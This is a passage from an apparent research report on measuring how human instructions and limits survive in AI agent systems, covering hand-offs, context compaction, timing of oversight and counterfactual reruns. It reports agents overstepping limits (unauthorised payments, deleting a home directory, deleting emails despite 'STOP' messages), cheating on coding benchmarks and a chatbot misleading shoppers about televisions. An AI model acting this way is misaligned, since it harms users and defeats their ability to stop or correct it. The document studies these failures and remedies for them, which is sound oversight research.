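Passing a task between agents adds a different opportunity for loss, since each agent may restate the task for the next one. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, offer a simple formula for this. If each hand-off preserves the person's intent with probability 1 − ε, then the share lost after *k* hand-offs is

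1 − (1 − ε)^k

If each hand-off loses 3% of the remaining intent (ε = 0.03), a chain loses 5.9% of the original intent after two hand-offs, 14.1% after five and 26.3% after ten. Darapaneni and colleagues present this as a conceptual model, and the 3% is an illustrative figure rather than a measured one.

The formula assumes that every hand-off loses the same share, that the losses are independent, and that nothing lost ever comes back. Independence matters a great deal because the total loss depends on how the failures overlap. If each of ten hand-offs has a 3% chance of dropping an instruction, the total loss is only 3% when the same badly worded instructions fail every time, but 30% when different instructions fail at each hand-off. Without knowing the overlap, we can't estimate much about a long chain from the 3% figure alone.

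DELEGATE-52 allows a rough check of the assumption that losses are equal, although it repeats edits and involves no hand-offs. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 3.2% of the content in the first round trip. At that rate, it would have kept 72% after ten round trips, but it kept 80.9%. GPT-5.4 kept 71.5%, compared with the 56% predicted by the same calculation. One plausible reason is that fragile documents break early, after which the average depends more on the robust ones.

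*MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on hand-offs, with a benchmark of 600 office tasks. Each task combines work the agents should do with actions the user has reserved. In one, the agents should check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but issue nothing until the user approves. They have the tools to both prepare and issue the payments, and nobody is trying to trick them.

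Xu and colleagues gave these tasks to single agents, to networks of equal agents, and to trees in which supervisors divide the work and pass it down through one, two or three levels. The table shows averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85% | 0.4% |
| Network of equals | 86% | 0.7% |
| Supervisors, one level | 94% | 2.7% |
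| Supervisors, two levels | 98% | 11.7% |
| Supervisors, three levels | 99% | 19.8% |

Agents passed the goal down very well, since the deeper trees finished more of the work, but they passed down the limits on their actions much less well. Adding agents wasn't enough to cause this, because a network of eight equal agents had as many working agents as the three-level tree and took unauthorised actions in fewer than 1% of tasks. But the deeper trees also had more hand-offs and gave agents more opportunities to use tools, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

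The results count against the formula. An AI judge recorded where each limit first went missing or became weaker, and more than 70% of these losses happened at the first hand-off, even in three-level trees. If losses were spread evenly over three hand-offs, only about a third would happen at the first. The share of tasks in which the limit was lost also didn't rise with depth. Limits seem most at risk when the lead agent first puts the user's request into its own words.

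Xu and colleagues conclude that deeper trees don't lose limits more often but give more agents the chance to act without them. Judging by their figures, this is only part of the explanation. The four models other than GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in about 24.5% of tasks in three-level trees, while the judge found a lost or weakened limit in fewer than 4%. At least five in six of those violations therefore came from runs in which the limit had apparently reached the agent that broke it. The judge missed about one in six of the losses that human raters had marked in a sample, but that is far too few to explain the difference.

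GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite pattern. It lost or weakened the limit in about 45% of tasks, far more often than any other model, yet its supervisor trees took unauthorised actions in only about 1%. When Xu and colleagues kept Sol as the lead agent and used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for the work below it, the rate of unauthorised actions rose to about 25%. The number of hand-offs hadn't changed, so anyone counting hand-offs should also record which model did what.

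Sol has failed to show restraint outside the benchmark too. Xu and colleagues describe a case from July 2026 in which a user asked a Codex agent running Sol to clean up one project folder, and a subagent instead deleted most of the user's home directory.

### Refusals and errors in a delegation chain

A hand-off can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 49 such requests, first directly and then through a lead agent that could delegate to a second copy of the same model. With delegation, the share of requests the system carried out in full rose for four models and fell for two.

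Both directions make sense, because a second agent adds another opportunity to refuse but receives only what the lead agent passes on, which may leave out whatever made the request obviously harmful. The lead agents were also under pressure to finish, such as a deadline, and the single agents weren't, so delegation may explain only part of the increase.

Information also gets lost when a subagent reports back to the lead agent. *Lost in Delegation* (2026) compared agents that searched the web themselves with agents that delegated the searching. On questions where a website refused access to a page, single agents answered about 73% correctly. Agents that had to delegate got 54% right, and those that could choose whether to delegate got 52%. A single agent sees the error and can try another source, whereas a lead agent receives only the subagent's final answer. The single and delegating agents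 didn't necessarily hit errors on the same questions, so some of the difference may come from how hard the questions were.

Even when evidence of a mistake is available, agents often ignore it. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude annotate 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The error that led to the failure typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on the contradiction. The early timing of these errors is another reason to doubt that every step carries the same risk. A check soon after the start could therefore be more useful than several later ones, though the study covered only failed runs and so can't show how many successful runs contained similar errors.

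### Instructions that vanish from memory

An agent can lose an instruction even without a hand-off. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long run approaches that limit, the agent's software usually has the model summarise the work so far, then replaces the full history with the summary, a process called compaction. If the summary omits an instruction that no file contains, the agent continues without it.

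This apparently happened to Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta, in February 2026. She had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so. That had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, she wrote that "it lost my original instruction". She told the agent "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept running commands. The explanation that compaction caused the loss is Yue's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* relies on her report.

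By 6:03 the agent had received several explicit human messages within three minutes. Counted from the most recent one, its actions would have been about as close to human feedback as an agent's can be.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with a smaller open model, gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the instruction to wait in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 and in 28 (37%) of the other 75.

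Repeating the instruction after compaction lowered the number from 30 to 13. One reason it didn't fall to zero may be that a summary can change the task as well as shorten it. In one example from the experiment, a request for suggestions became a task to delete promotional emails and spam.

Stronger models lose instructions too, some kinds far more than others. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real coding sessions containing 269 user instructions. The next summary preserved 81% of them. It dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover what it is building by looking at its own files, but an instruction like "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the conversation.

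This matches the pattern in *MASDRIFT*, where limits were lost while goals survived. The timing is also similar. On a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that the first summary dropped 0.92 rules on average, and the tenth was missing 1.93. If each summary had dropped the same share of the remaining rules as the first, about 2.9 would have been missing by the tenth. Models differed widely, with summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex missing 2.73 rules and those by Claude Opus 4.6 only 0.51. The cheating in these runs began before the first compaction, so losing the rules didn't start it.

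Compaction leaves the hand-off count at zero and barely affects the action count, but it adds a link to the feedback path because the instruction now reaches the action through a summary. A log should therefore record each summary in full. It would also help to record whether the exact words of a rule were still in the agent's context when it acted. A simple text search could check this, but finding the words wouldn't prove that the rule had any effect. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes instructions that compaction deletes from instructions that remain in a long context but lose their effect, and a text search would detect only the deletions.

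The most promising remedies avoid passing the person's instructions through repeated summaries or hand-offs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues built a tool that extracts constraints from the conversation, stores them separately and attaches them to each new summary. It preserved more than 90% of the constraints, compared with an average of 17% for ordinary compaction in the same tests. For hand-offs, Xu and colleagues used a separate agent to check every pending tool call against permissions drawn from the user's original request. This reduced unauthorised actions for every set of models they tested and lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points. When the agents instead passed the permissions from one to the next, they narrowed them so much that the system blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the task required.

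## Timing the gap between human input and action

An action count is the same for an email sent ten seconds after an instruction and one sent the next morning, if the agent did nothing in between. But the instruction may have gone out of date overnight, so it makes sense to measure time as well.

### Three clocks

Lag is the time from a feedback event to an action. Two other clocks start when the action happens:

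noticing time = the time until a person first sees what the agent did

undo window = the time until nobody can reverse it

A person can still repair a mistake if the time to notice it plus the time to reverse the action is shorter than the undo window.

In the customer-records case, the deletion came 38 minutes after the manager's approval. Suppose the database keeps deleted records for 24 hours and restoring them takes one hour. If the manager reads a report six hours after the deletion, she has 17 hours left to start restoring the records. If the deletion happens on a Friday and she reads the report on Monday, the records are gone, even though the lag between approval and deletion is still 38 minutes.

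A long lag can come with a generous undo window. An Auto Buy order may come six months after the shopper ticked the box, but the shopper then has 24 hours to cancel it. When Muse gave a buyer Matt Robb's home address, the lag was about a day at most, but there was no undo window because the buyer could not be made to forget the address.

Lag is the easiest of these to measure, since it needs only two timestamps from the agent's log. Measuring noticing time requires a record of when a person opened the result, though opening it doesn't prove they read it. The undo window depends on things outside the agent, such as a shop's cancellation policy or a database's backups, so the agent's developer may not know how long it is.

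### Why minutes mislead

Elapsed time is a poor measure of how much an agent has done. Anthropic offers a Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times faster. If generating output took up all of a 45-minute run, the same work would take 18 minutes in Fast Mode. The time between human input and the agent's final action would be much shorter, although the agent would have made the same decisions with the same amount of human input.

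The lag also underestimates work done in parallel. Ten subagents that work at the same time for six minutes do an hour of work in total but add only six minutes to the lag. One remedy is to report both the lag and agent time, which is the total working time of all the agents since the feedback event.

Agent time shouldn't replace lag, because the two relate to different causes of failure. An agent's mistakes accumulate as it works, so agent time or an action count is better for tracking them. A person's wishes and the state of the world change whether or not the agent is working, so lag better indicates how outdated an instruction may be.

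Speed also makes mistakes harder to catch in time. If an agent acts every ten seconds and its user takes two minutes to spot a mistake, the agent takes 12 more actions in the meantime, or 30 if it runs 2.5 times as fast.

Another common figure measures task difficulty rather than lag. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The model might finish much sooner, and the estimate assumes that nobody interacts with it while it works.

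### How long people leave a coding agent alone

The most detailed public data on lag in everyday use comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The researchers timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was around 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months.

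The longest turns changed much more. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic thinks better models can't be the whole explanation. Users may also have come to trust the tool more or given it more ambitious work. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, possibly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined tasks at work.

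People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

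That seems plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting their settings. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but not how alert they were during the other 91% of turns.

When Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons users interrupted it, 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it did this more often than users interrupted it. Each question gives the user a chance to provide new input, which would reset the lag between human input and action.

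The same study sampled tool calls by business customers' agents. A person was involved in some way in 87% of the calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. We would expect this drop if approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Both percentages are upper bounds because Claude tends to overcount human involvement.

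Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If such calls were spread evenly and independently, a run of 100 actions would still have a 55% chance of containing at least one, though in practice they probably cluster in certain kinds of work. The figure also doesn't measure how long an action can be undone, so one that someone can reverse for a month counts the same as one they can reverse for a minute.

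The data is also limited to one company's models, and the Claude Code figures come overwhelmingly from programming, where people can test the results. For the customers' agents, Anthropic couldn't tell real work from safety tests or see whether a person reviewed the result later. Because the researchers sampled individual calls, agents that make many calls count for more.

The turn-length data are about ten months old, so they may well understate how long people let current agents run without input. Anthropic's later study of coding sessions reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, but that total could consist of a few long turns or many short ones.

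Turn length also measures only how long an agent ran, not how long it could have run before its work got worse. Roboticists have been measuring the latter for more than 20 years.

### Neglect time

*Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposes measuring how a robot's effectiveness declines after its user stops paying attention to it. The neglect time is how long the robot's effectiveness stays above the lowest acceptable level after the user last attended to it.

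Their example is a robot that drives in whatever direction its user chooses and stops when it hits a tree or a rock. On any one trip, its effectiveness stays at its maximum until the robot stops, then drops to zero. The distance to an obstacle varies from trip to trip, so averaging over many trips turns these sudden drops into a smooth downward curve. Likewise, a gradual average decline in AI agents' performance may hide runs that go perfectly well and then fail all at once.

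The curve depends on the task as well as the robot. More trees per acre would shorten the neglect time, but a larger forest with the same density would not. Similarly, a long programming task shouldn't reduce an agent's neglect time if it has no more pitfalls per hour than a short one.

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, measured such curves by having forty students guide simulated robots through mazes. When a student finished instructing a robot, the software took it away for a randomly chosen time, and the student guided another robot or did two-digit arithmetic until the first one came back. This let the researchers control how long each robot went without attention. They measured a robot's performance at each moment as its speed toward the goal divided by the speed it could have reached on the best route.

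The students controlled a robot in three ways: steering it with a joystick, telling it what to do at the next junction, or giving it a series of points to visit. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots given a series of points still performed at about 40% of capacity, while the others were at or near zero.

The comparison was less one-sided with a real robot in a condemned building, where eight people played Tetris as their second task. Giving the robot a series of points still made it more tolerant of neglect, but junction-by-junction control reached higher performance, largely because the robot's estimate of its position on the map wasn't always accurate. A neglect curve from a simulator may therefore not hold in the real world, and the same is probably true of one from an AI benchmark.

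### How many robots one person can manage

Crandall and colleagues also measured interaction time, which is how long a person must spend with a robot to bring it back to peak performance. Together, the two times give the fan-out, the largest number of similar, independent robots that one person can manage:

fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

If a robot's neglect time, the time it can go without attention, is three times as long as an interaction takes, its user can attend to three other robots during it and manage four in total. In a mixed team, each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the user to attend to the others.

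Crandall and colleagues tested whether measurements from individual robots could predict the performance of a team. They took these measurements with 13 people, then asked 24 others to run teams of three robots that had to find nine goals. Users directed some robots junction by junction, while other robots planned their own routes to a region the user chose.

The predicted completion times were mostly close to the real ones and ranked the possible teams almost perfectly, but they were too pessimistic for the teams that relied on junction-by-junction control in complicated mazes. In those teams, people stationed robots in different areas and ignored any with no goal nearby. The formula assumes that robots work independently, but here any robot could collect any goal, so people could neglect one without losing much.

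The formula could apply to AI agents too. Suppose a coding agent can work for 12 minutes before its work falls below standard, and redirecting it takes three minutes. One person could manage five agents. But that person would have to remember what each agent was doing, and if that raised the interaction time to four minutes, the number would drop to four. Agents editing the same program also aren't independent, since one can break what another has built.

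Interface design also affects interaction time. In *Measuring the Intelligence of a Robot and its Interface*, Crandall and Goodrich imagine a display that describes the obstacles around a robot in words, so the operator has to build a mental picture before giving any instruction. A user who returns to a coding agent and finds 200 lines of log has much the same problem.

Neglect time also has the weaknesses of any measurement in minutes. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. If the coding agents worked at half speed, their neglect time would double to 24 minutes and one person could manage nine of them. But nine agents at half speed do only as much work as four and a half at full speed, which is less than the original five.

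Neglect time is the closest existing measurement to a curve of performance against feedback distance. Its main drawback for AI agents is that someone must be able to judge performance during the work. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that approaches its goal quickly but is heading into a dead end. Similarly, a coding agent can pass more and more tests with a design that will have to be thrown away. Neglect time is also measured from a person's attention, which might be a glance that changed nothing, whereas lag is measured from input meant to shape what the agent does.

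### Delays in both directions

Signal delay can make a person's input late even when they are paying full attention. In the 1960s, the engineer William Ferrell asked people to control a remote mechanical hand whose movements they could see only after a delay. They adopted what he called a "move-and-wait" strategy, making a small movement and waiting to see the result before moving again. This kept them accurate, but the total time increased with the delay. Waiting three seconds after each of 20 movements adds a minute. With a vehicle on Mars and a 28-minute round trip for each signal, 20 movements would take more than nine hours.

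Approving an agent's actions one at a time is a form of move-and-wait. If the customer-records agents had asked the manager about each of the 46 actions they took after her approval, and each answer had taken two minutes, the job would have taken 92 minutes longer. Olsen and Goodrich compare communication delay to neglect and note that similar techniques help with both, such as giving a robot a series of points to visit rather than steering it. Broad instructions to an AI agent save time for the same reason, but the agent then acts for longer without human input.

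An agent that needs a decision from a person may also have to wait, without knowing when the answer will come. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes software assistants, each called Friday, that helped a research group with tasks such as rescheduling meetings. A Friday could ask its user whether they would attend a meeting, but the user might not reply until the other attendees were already waiting. If it decided for itself, it might be wrong.

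Scerri and colleagues also let the assistants delay a decision. A Friday could tell the others that the meeting would start late, wait longer for its user to answer, and decide for itself only if no answer came. This inconvenienced people slightly but gave the user more time to prevent a mistake. Current agents could do something similar by saving an email as a draft or scheduling a payment for the next day. This lengthens the lag between human input and action, but makes the outcome safer if the user checks the draft or payment in time.

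### Predicting when to check again

A neglect curve comes from watching many runs. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, instead proposes a formula for autonomy time, the average time a system of AI agents can run before its quality falls below a required level. If quality drifts downward at a steady rate,

autonomy time = quality buffer / drift rate

The buffer is how far the system starts above the required level. If an agent starts at a 90% success rate, the required level is 80%, and the success rate falls by two percentage points an hour, the autonomy time is 0.10/0.02 = 5 hours.

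Random ups and downs don't change this average time. When quality reaches the minimum, it has fallen by exactly the buffer. The random changes average out to zero, so on average the steady drift causes the whole fall, which takes a time equal to the buffer divided by the drift rate.

But randomness greatly affects when to check. Suppose that, besides drifting, quality changes at random, with a standard deviation of two percentage points over an hour. Runs still take five hours on average to fall below the minimum, but about 59% will have done so by then, because a few very long runs pull the average up. To catch nine runs in ten before they fall below the minimum, someone would have to check after about 2.6 hours.

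Azevedo calculates the buffer by subtracting the required quality and a penalty for complexity from the best quality the system can reach. The penalty is larger when agents have more freedom to choose tools and routes. For a partly reconstructed software workflow, the best quality is about 0.86, the requirement is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.046, which leaves a buffer of 0.064. Dividing this buffer by a drift of 0.012 gives about 5.3 time units.

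Azevedo also explains how a reviewer's corrections can hide a decline. If a reviewer catches 70% of an agent's errors, an agent that is right 66.7% of the time produces finished work that is right 90% of the time. If the agent's own accuracy then falls by two points an hour, the accuracy of the finished work falls by only 0.6 points an hour. Someone who applied that smaller rate to the ten-point buffer, and then removed the reviewer, would expect the buffer to last nearly 17 hours instead of five. It is therefore important to measure the agent's output before anyone corrects it.

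The formula is easy to use, but it hasn't been tested on real agents. Azevedo tested it in simulations built on the model's own assumptions. Doubling the drift rate roughly halved the autonomy time, as predicted, but the formula still overestimated the simulated times by about 20%.

Steady drift is also a doubtful assumption for a single run, because much of the damage in the studies of delegation came early or in occasional large losses. The formula seems better suited to a system that handles work continuously over weeks while its surroundings slowly change.

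### Instructions that outlast their withdrawal

Measuring lag requires knowing which instruction still applies. People often change their minds, and an agent may keep following the old request. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called IntentFlux to measure this. It takes tasks that a program or an established scoring method can grade, such as writing code or database queries, and turns each one into a conversation in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. A withdrawn requirement stays in the test only if following it would change the grade.

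All eight models tested did much worse in these conversations. When the final version of the task came in a single message, the models solved between 58% and 64% of the tasks perfectly. In the conversations with the most changes, they solved between 18% and 26% of the tasks perfectly. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, dropped from 59% to 18%.

The hardest conversations were also long, averaging 37 turns in one set of tests, so their length could have made them hard. To check this, Zhang and colleagues gave the full task in the first message, then added messages confirming that nothing had changed, until the conversation was as long as the original.

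| How the model received the task | Average score |
|---|---|
| One message | 0.778 |
| First message, then confirmations that nothing had changed | 0.734 |
| A conversation of the same length, with changes | 0.469 |

In these results, conflict between instructions reduced performance far more than age did. Performance barely dropped in the middle row, where the whole instruction was as old as it could be. It dropped much further in the bottom row, where some of the requirements were much more recent but conflicted with older ones.

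A withdrawn requirement may not have caused every failure, since a model also has to piece the final task together from many messages. Zhang and colleagues gave a model a list of only the requirements that still applied. On conversations of medium difficulty, a list compiled by another model raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467, and a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549. That is still well below 0.778, perhaps because the old conversation remained in view. Two existing tools that condense a long history scored 0.354 and 0.392, close to the original 0.367. A summary can accurately record both the old request and the new one without making clear which is current.

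A log for measuring lag should record when a person gave each instruction and when they withdrew or replaced it. If an agent acts on a request ten minutes after the user cancelled it, the action is wrong even though the lag from the user's latest message is short.

### Timing feedback during training

In training, feedback usually comes after the behaviour it judges, so the software has to work out which behaviour the person meant. This is difficult even when the delay is under a second. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) trained a small wheeled robot with an algorithm called COACH while a person pressed buttons to reward or punish it. People typically react 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they judge. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds, so it had typically made 6 to 24 more decisions by the time someone pressed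 a button.

COACH accounts for the gap between an action and the human's feedback with a delay setting, which was six decisions, or about 0.2 seconds, for the robot. It then spreads the feedback over earlier decisions, giving less weight to older ones. The weight halved about every 14 decisions (roughly half a second) for ordinary feedback, but only about every four minutes for an especially strong reward. Training each behaviour took less than two minutes, so a strong reward at the end still gave the earliest decisions about 70% of full weight.

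The right delay depends on the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) adapted COACH to the video game Minecraft, where each decision took just over a second, and found that a delay of one decision worked. The robot's delay of six decisions would have credited each button press to something the agent did more than six seconds earlier.

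Feedback can also go out of date as the learner improves. MacGlashan and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal without walking on the grass, and to score each step from −50 to 50. In the last round, every dog took the same safe but slow route. People gave its first step an average of +9.8 if the dog had previously walked straight across the grass, but −18.3 if it had taken the slow route all along. A rating therefore partly reflects how the learner had been behaving, and applying it to a much later version could reward something the person would now criticise.

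These results favour quick feedback, but people sometimes need to wait before they can judge well. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who rates the chatbot at the end of the conversation is partly predicting how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction by making a product sound better than it is. In one example, a chatbot trained on immediate ratings said two televisions had the 8K resolution the shopper wanted, when neither did.

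In Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), an evaluator rates the conversation later, after a language model has simulated the shopper's decision and its result, such as whether the television has 8K resolution. The chatbot can still influence what the shopper buys, but it can't change which features the product has.

Liang and colleagues used a language model as the evaluator during training, then tested the finished chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirements.

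| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people liked both chatbots about equally, so ratings collected at that point would not have revealed the problem. The same kind of training also reduced made-up answers on a separate benchmark unrelated to shopping, while training on immediate ratings left them about as common as before.

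This is good evidence that a longer gap between behaviour and feedback can make the feedback better, although the models were small and the purchases weren't real. Simulating the outcome also avoids waiting for it or exposing people to real harm. But even with hindsight, evaluators can judge only the consequences they see. The buyers in the experiment learned whether the television had the right resolution, so the chatbot could still have earned a good rating for one that would break after a year.

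## Testing whether a person's input changes what an agent does

An agent can act seconds after an instruction and still do exactly what it would have done without it. Rerunning the agent with a different instruction can reveal this, but counts and time measurements can't.

### Comparing two sets of runs

To test an input, an evaluator first restores everything to how it was when the person gave it, including the agent's messages, the files and databases it could access, and the model's settings. The evaluator then runs the agent from that point many times with the input and many times without it, and counts how often the action occurs in each set. The repetition is necessary because language models usually generate text partly at random. The evaluator can also reverse the input, which suits approvals because a person who didn't say "yes" would usually have said "no" rather than nothing.

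A natural definition of influence is the total variation distance between the two sets of actions:

influence = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

P(a) is the share of runs with the input in which the agent takes action *a*, Q(a) is the same share for runs without the input, and the sum covers every possible action. The result is 0 if the input makes no difference and 1 if the two sets of runs have no action in common. If only two outcomes matter, such as deleting records or not, influence is the difference between the percentage of runs in which the agent deletes records with the input and the percentage without it.

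The following numbers for the customer-records case are invented. Without the manager's rule against unapproved deletions, 61 of 100 runs delete records, whether one agent does the whole job or hands it on. With the rule, 4 of 100 runs delete records when one agent does everything, so the rule's influence is 0.61 − 0.04 = 0.57. After two hand-offs, 38 of 100 runs delete records, and the influence falls to 0.23. The rule therefore prevents about 93% of deletions when one agent does everything, but only about 38% after two hand-offs.

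These reruns have to start from the manager's original message. Suppose they started just before the deletion instead, with an edit to remove the rule from what the database agent could see. If the hand-offs had already lost the rule, there would be nothing to remove, and the measured influence would be zero. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, make the general point that editing an agent's history at a late step measures only the direct effect of what the agent sees there. To measure the total effect, the reruns must branch off before the event being tested.

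### How many reruns are enough

With *n* runs in each set and action rates of *p* and *q*, the standard error of the difference is

√( (p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)) / n )

For rates of 61% and 38% with 100 runs each, this gives a 95% margin of about 0.13, so the influence after two hand-offs could be from 0.10 to 0.36. Reducing the margin to 0.05 would take about 730 runs of each kind. At 50 minutes per run, that is roughly 50 days of agent time, but the runs can be done in parallel. The drop in influence is easier to establish, because 4 and 38 deletions in 100 runs differ by far more than chance would explain.

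Small samples from real use often can't show whether a person's input changed what an agent did. In the coding sessions that Salle and colleagues examined, agents violated 7 of the 24 instructions that a summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). A gap this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.28). The sessions also differed in other ways, a problem that rerunning the agent from a single starting point would avoid.

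Sorting actions into many types makes chance differences look like influence. If an agent is equally likely to choose any of 20 actions and the input has no effect, two sets of 100 runs will differ by a total variation of about 0.24 on average. That is slightly more than the rule's influence after two hand-offs. It therefore makes sense to choose one or two important actions in advance, and to compare two sets of runs with identical inputs to see how much they differ by chance.

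Some existing methods also rerun the agent without the change for comparison, and others don't. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) deletes one document from an agent's search results, replays the run from that step, and attributes any difference to the deletion. That attribution is valid only if the agent would otherwise have repeated itself exactly, and Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that hosted models can vary even at the setting meant to remove randomness. *ReplayRCA* (2026) accounts for this variation with a placebo: it runs five fresh continuations from a corrected action, then restores the same state and runs five more from the agent's original action. Five continuations are too few to judge a single failure, since each one moves the success rate by 20 percentage points, but an average over many failures can still be useful.

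### What such tests have found

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran an experiment very similar to the invented one. Five models worked on ten simulated jobs, such as preparing a refund or a supplier order, and in each job the agent could take an action it had no authority to take. It took an unauthorised action in 62% of the 250 runs where it saw a summary that omitted the limits on its authority, and in none of the 250 matching runs where the limits were visible.

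The limits therefore had an influence of 0.62. The researchers deliberately left the limits out of the summaries, so this figure doesn't show how often ordinary summaries cause violations. Influence ranged across models from 0.30 for hy4-preview to 0.92 for MiniMax M2.7. The lower figure is better here because hy4-preview usually stayed within the limits even when they were missing from its summary. Low influence can mean that an agent either ignored an input or didn't need it, so reports should always give both action rates alongside the difference between them.

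*Governance Decay* tested seven models and measured a loss of influence similar to the one in the customer-records case. Agents took a prohibited action in 47% of runs with no policy, 0% with the policy visible, and 30% after the software had summarised the conversation containing the policy. Summarising therefore reduced the policy's influence from 0.47 to 0.17.

One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, took prohibited actions in 37% of runs with no policy and 59% after a summary. The influence measured by total variation would be 0.22, which doesn't show that prohibited actions became more common. Each percentage comes from only 27 runs, so the increase may be due to chance, but it is another reason to report both rates.

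*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) suggests that checking whether a rule survives each hand-off is a poor substitute for reruns. Repeated compression over several hand-offs removed or weakened 97.2% of the constraints, and agents then took forbidden actions 31.9% of the time. Messages that deferred the question of who owned a decision disabled fewer constraints (76.7%) but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8% of the time). When agents received the original record directly, they took no forbidden actions.

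### Would this particular run have gone differently?

The manager might ask whether the run that deleted her records would still have deleted them if she had repeated the rule in her approval. Reruns with new random numbers show how often such runs delete records, but not what would have happened in this one. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) describes a way to keep the original run's randomness fixed. A language model can choose each piece of text by adding a separate random number to each candidate's log-probability and taking the highest total. If the software saves those numbers, someone can edit the prompt and replay the run with the same ones.

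This works less well as the new run moves away from the old one, which can happen quickly. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed a web-browsing agent's chosen action from its list of options and reran the agent. At the next step, the agent made the same choice in the original and altered runs in only 28% of pairs.

*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi, Lally and colleagues, 2024) defines when an observed path stops being informative about an imagined one. A Markov decision process is a model of step-by-step decisions in which the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. At a given step, the observed path has one-step influence on the imagined path if at least one next state is possible on both. Otherwise, the observed path gives no information about what happens next on the imagined path,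 and the probabilities there are the same as if nothing had been observed.

Suppose the next state after the delete command could be either "records gone" or "command failed". In the imagined run, the agent asks permission instead, and the next state is either "manager agrees" or "manager refuses". The two runs have no possible next states in common, so the chance outcome of the original run can't be used to predict the manager's answer.

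Requiring overlap at every step would rule out most interesting alternatives, so Kazemi and colleagues define *k*-step influence, which requires only that some route from the imagined position has an overlap at least once within *k* steps. A larger *k* lets the imagined path stray further. When fewer than *k* steps of the observed path remain, they assume that the influence holds.

One test used a small grid where the observed path fell into a trap. With *k* at 6 or below, no permitted alternative did better, but with *k* at 7 or above, an alternative path could reach the goal. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, finding a better outcome for a patient who had died also required a large *k*, because changing the early treatment led far from the observed path. For a patient who was still ill at the end, a *k* of 3 was enough. This suggests that the record of a disaster may be least informative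 about the alternatives that would have avoided it.

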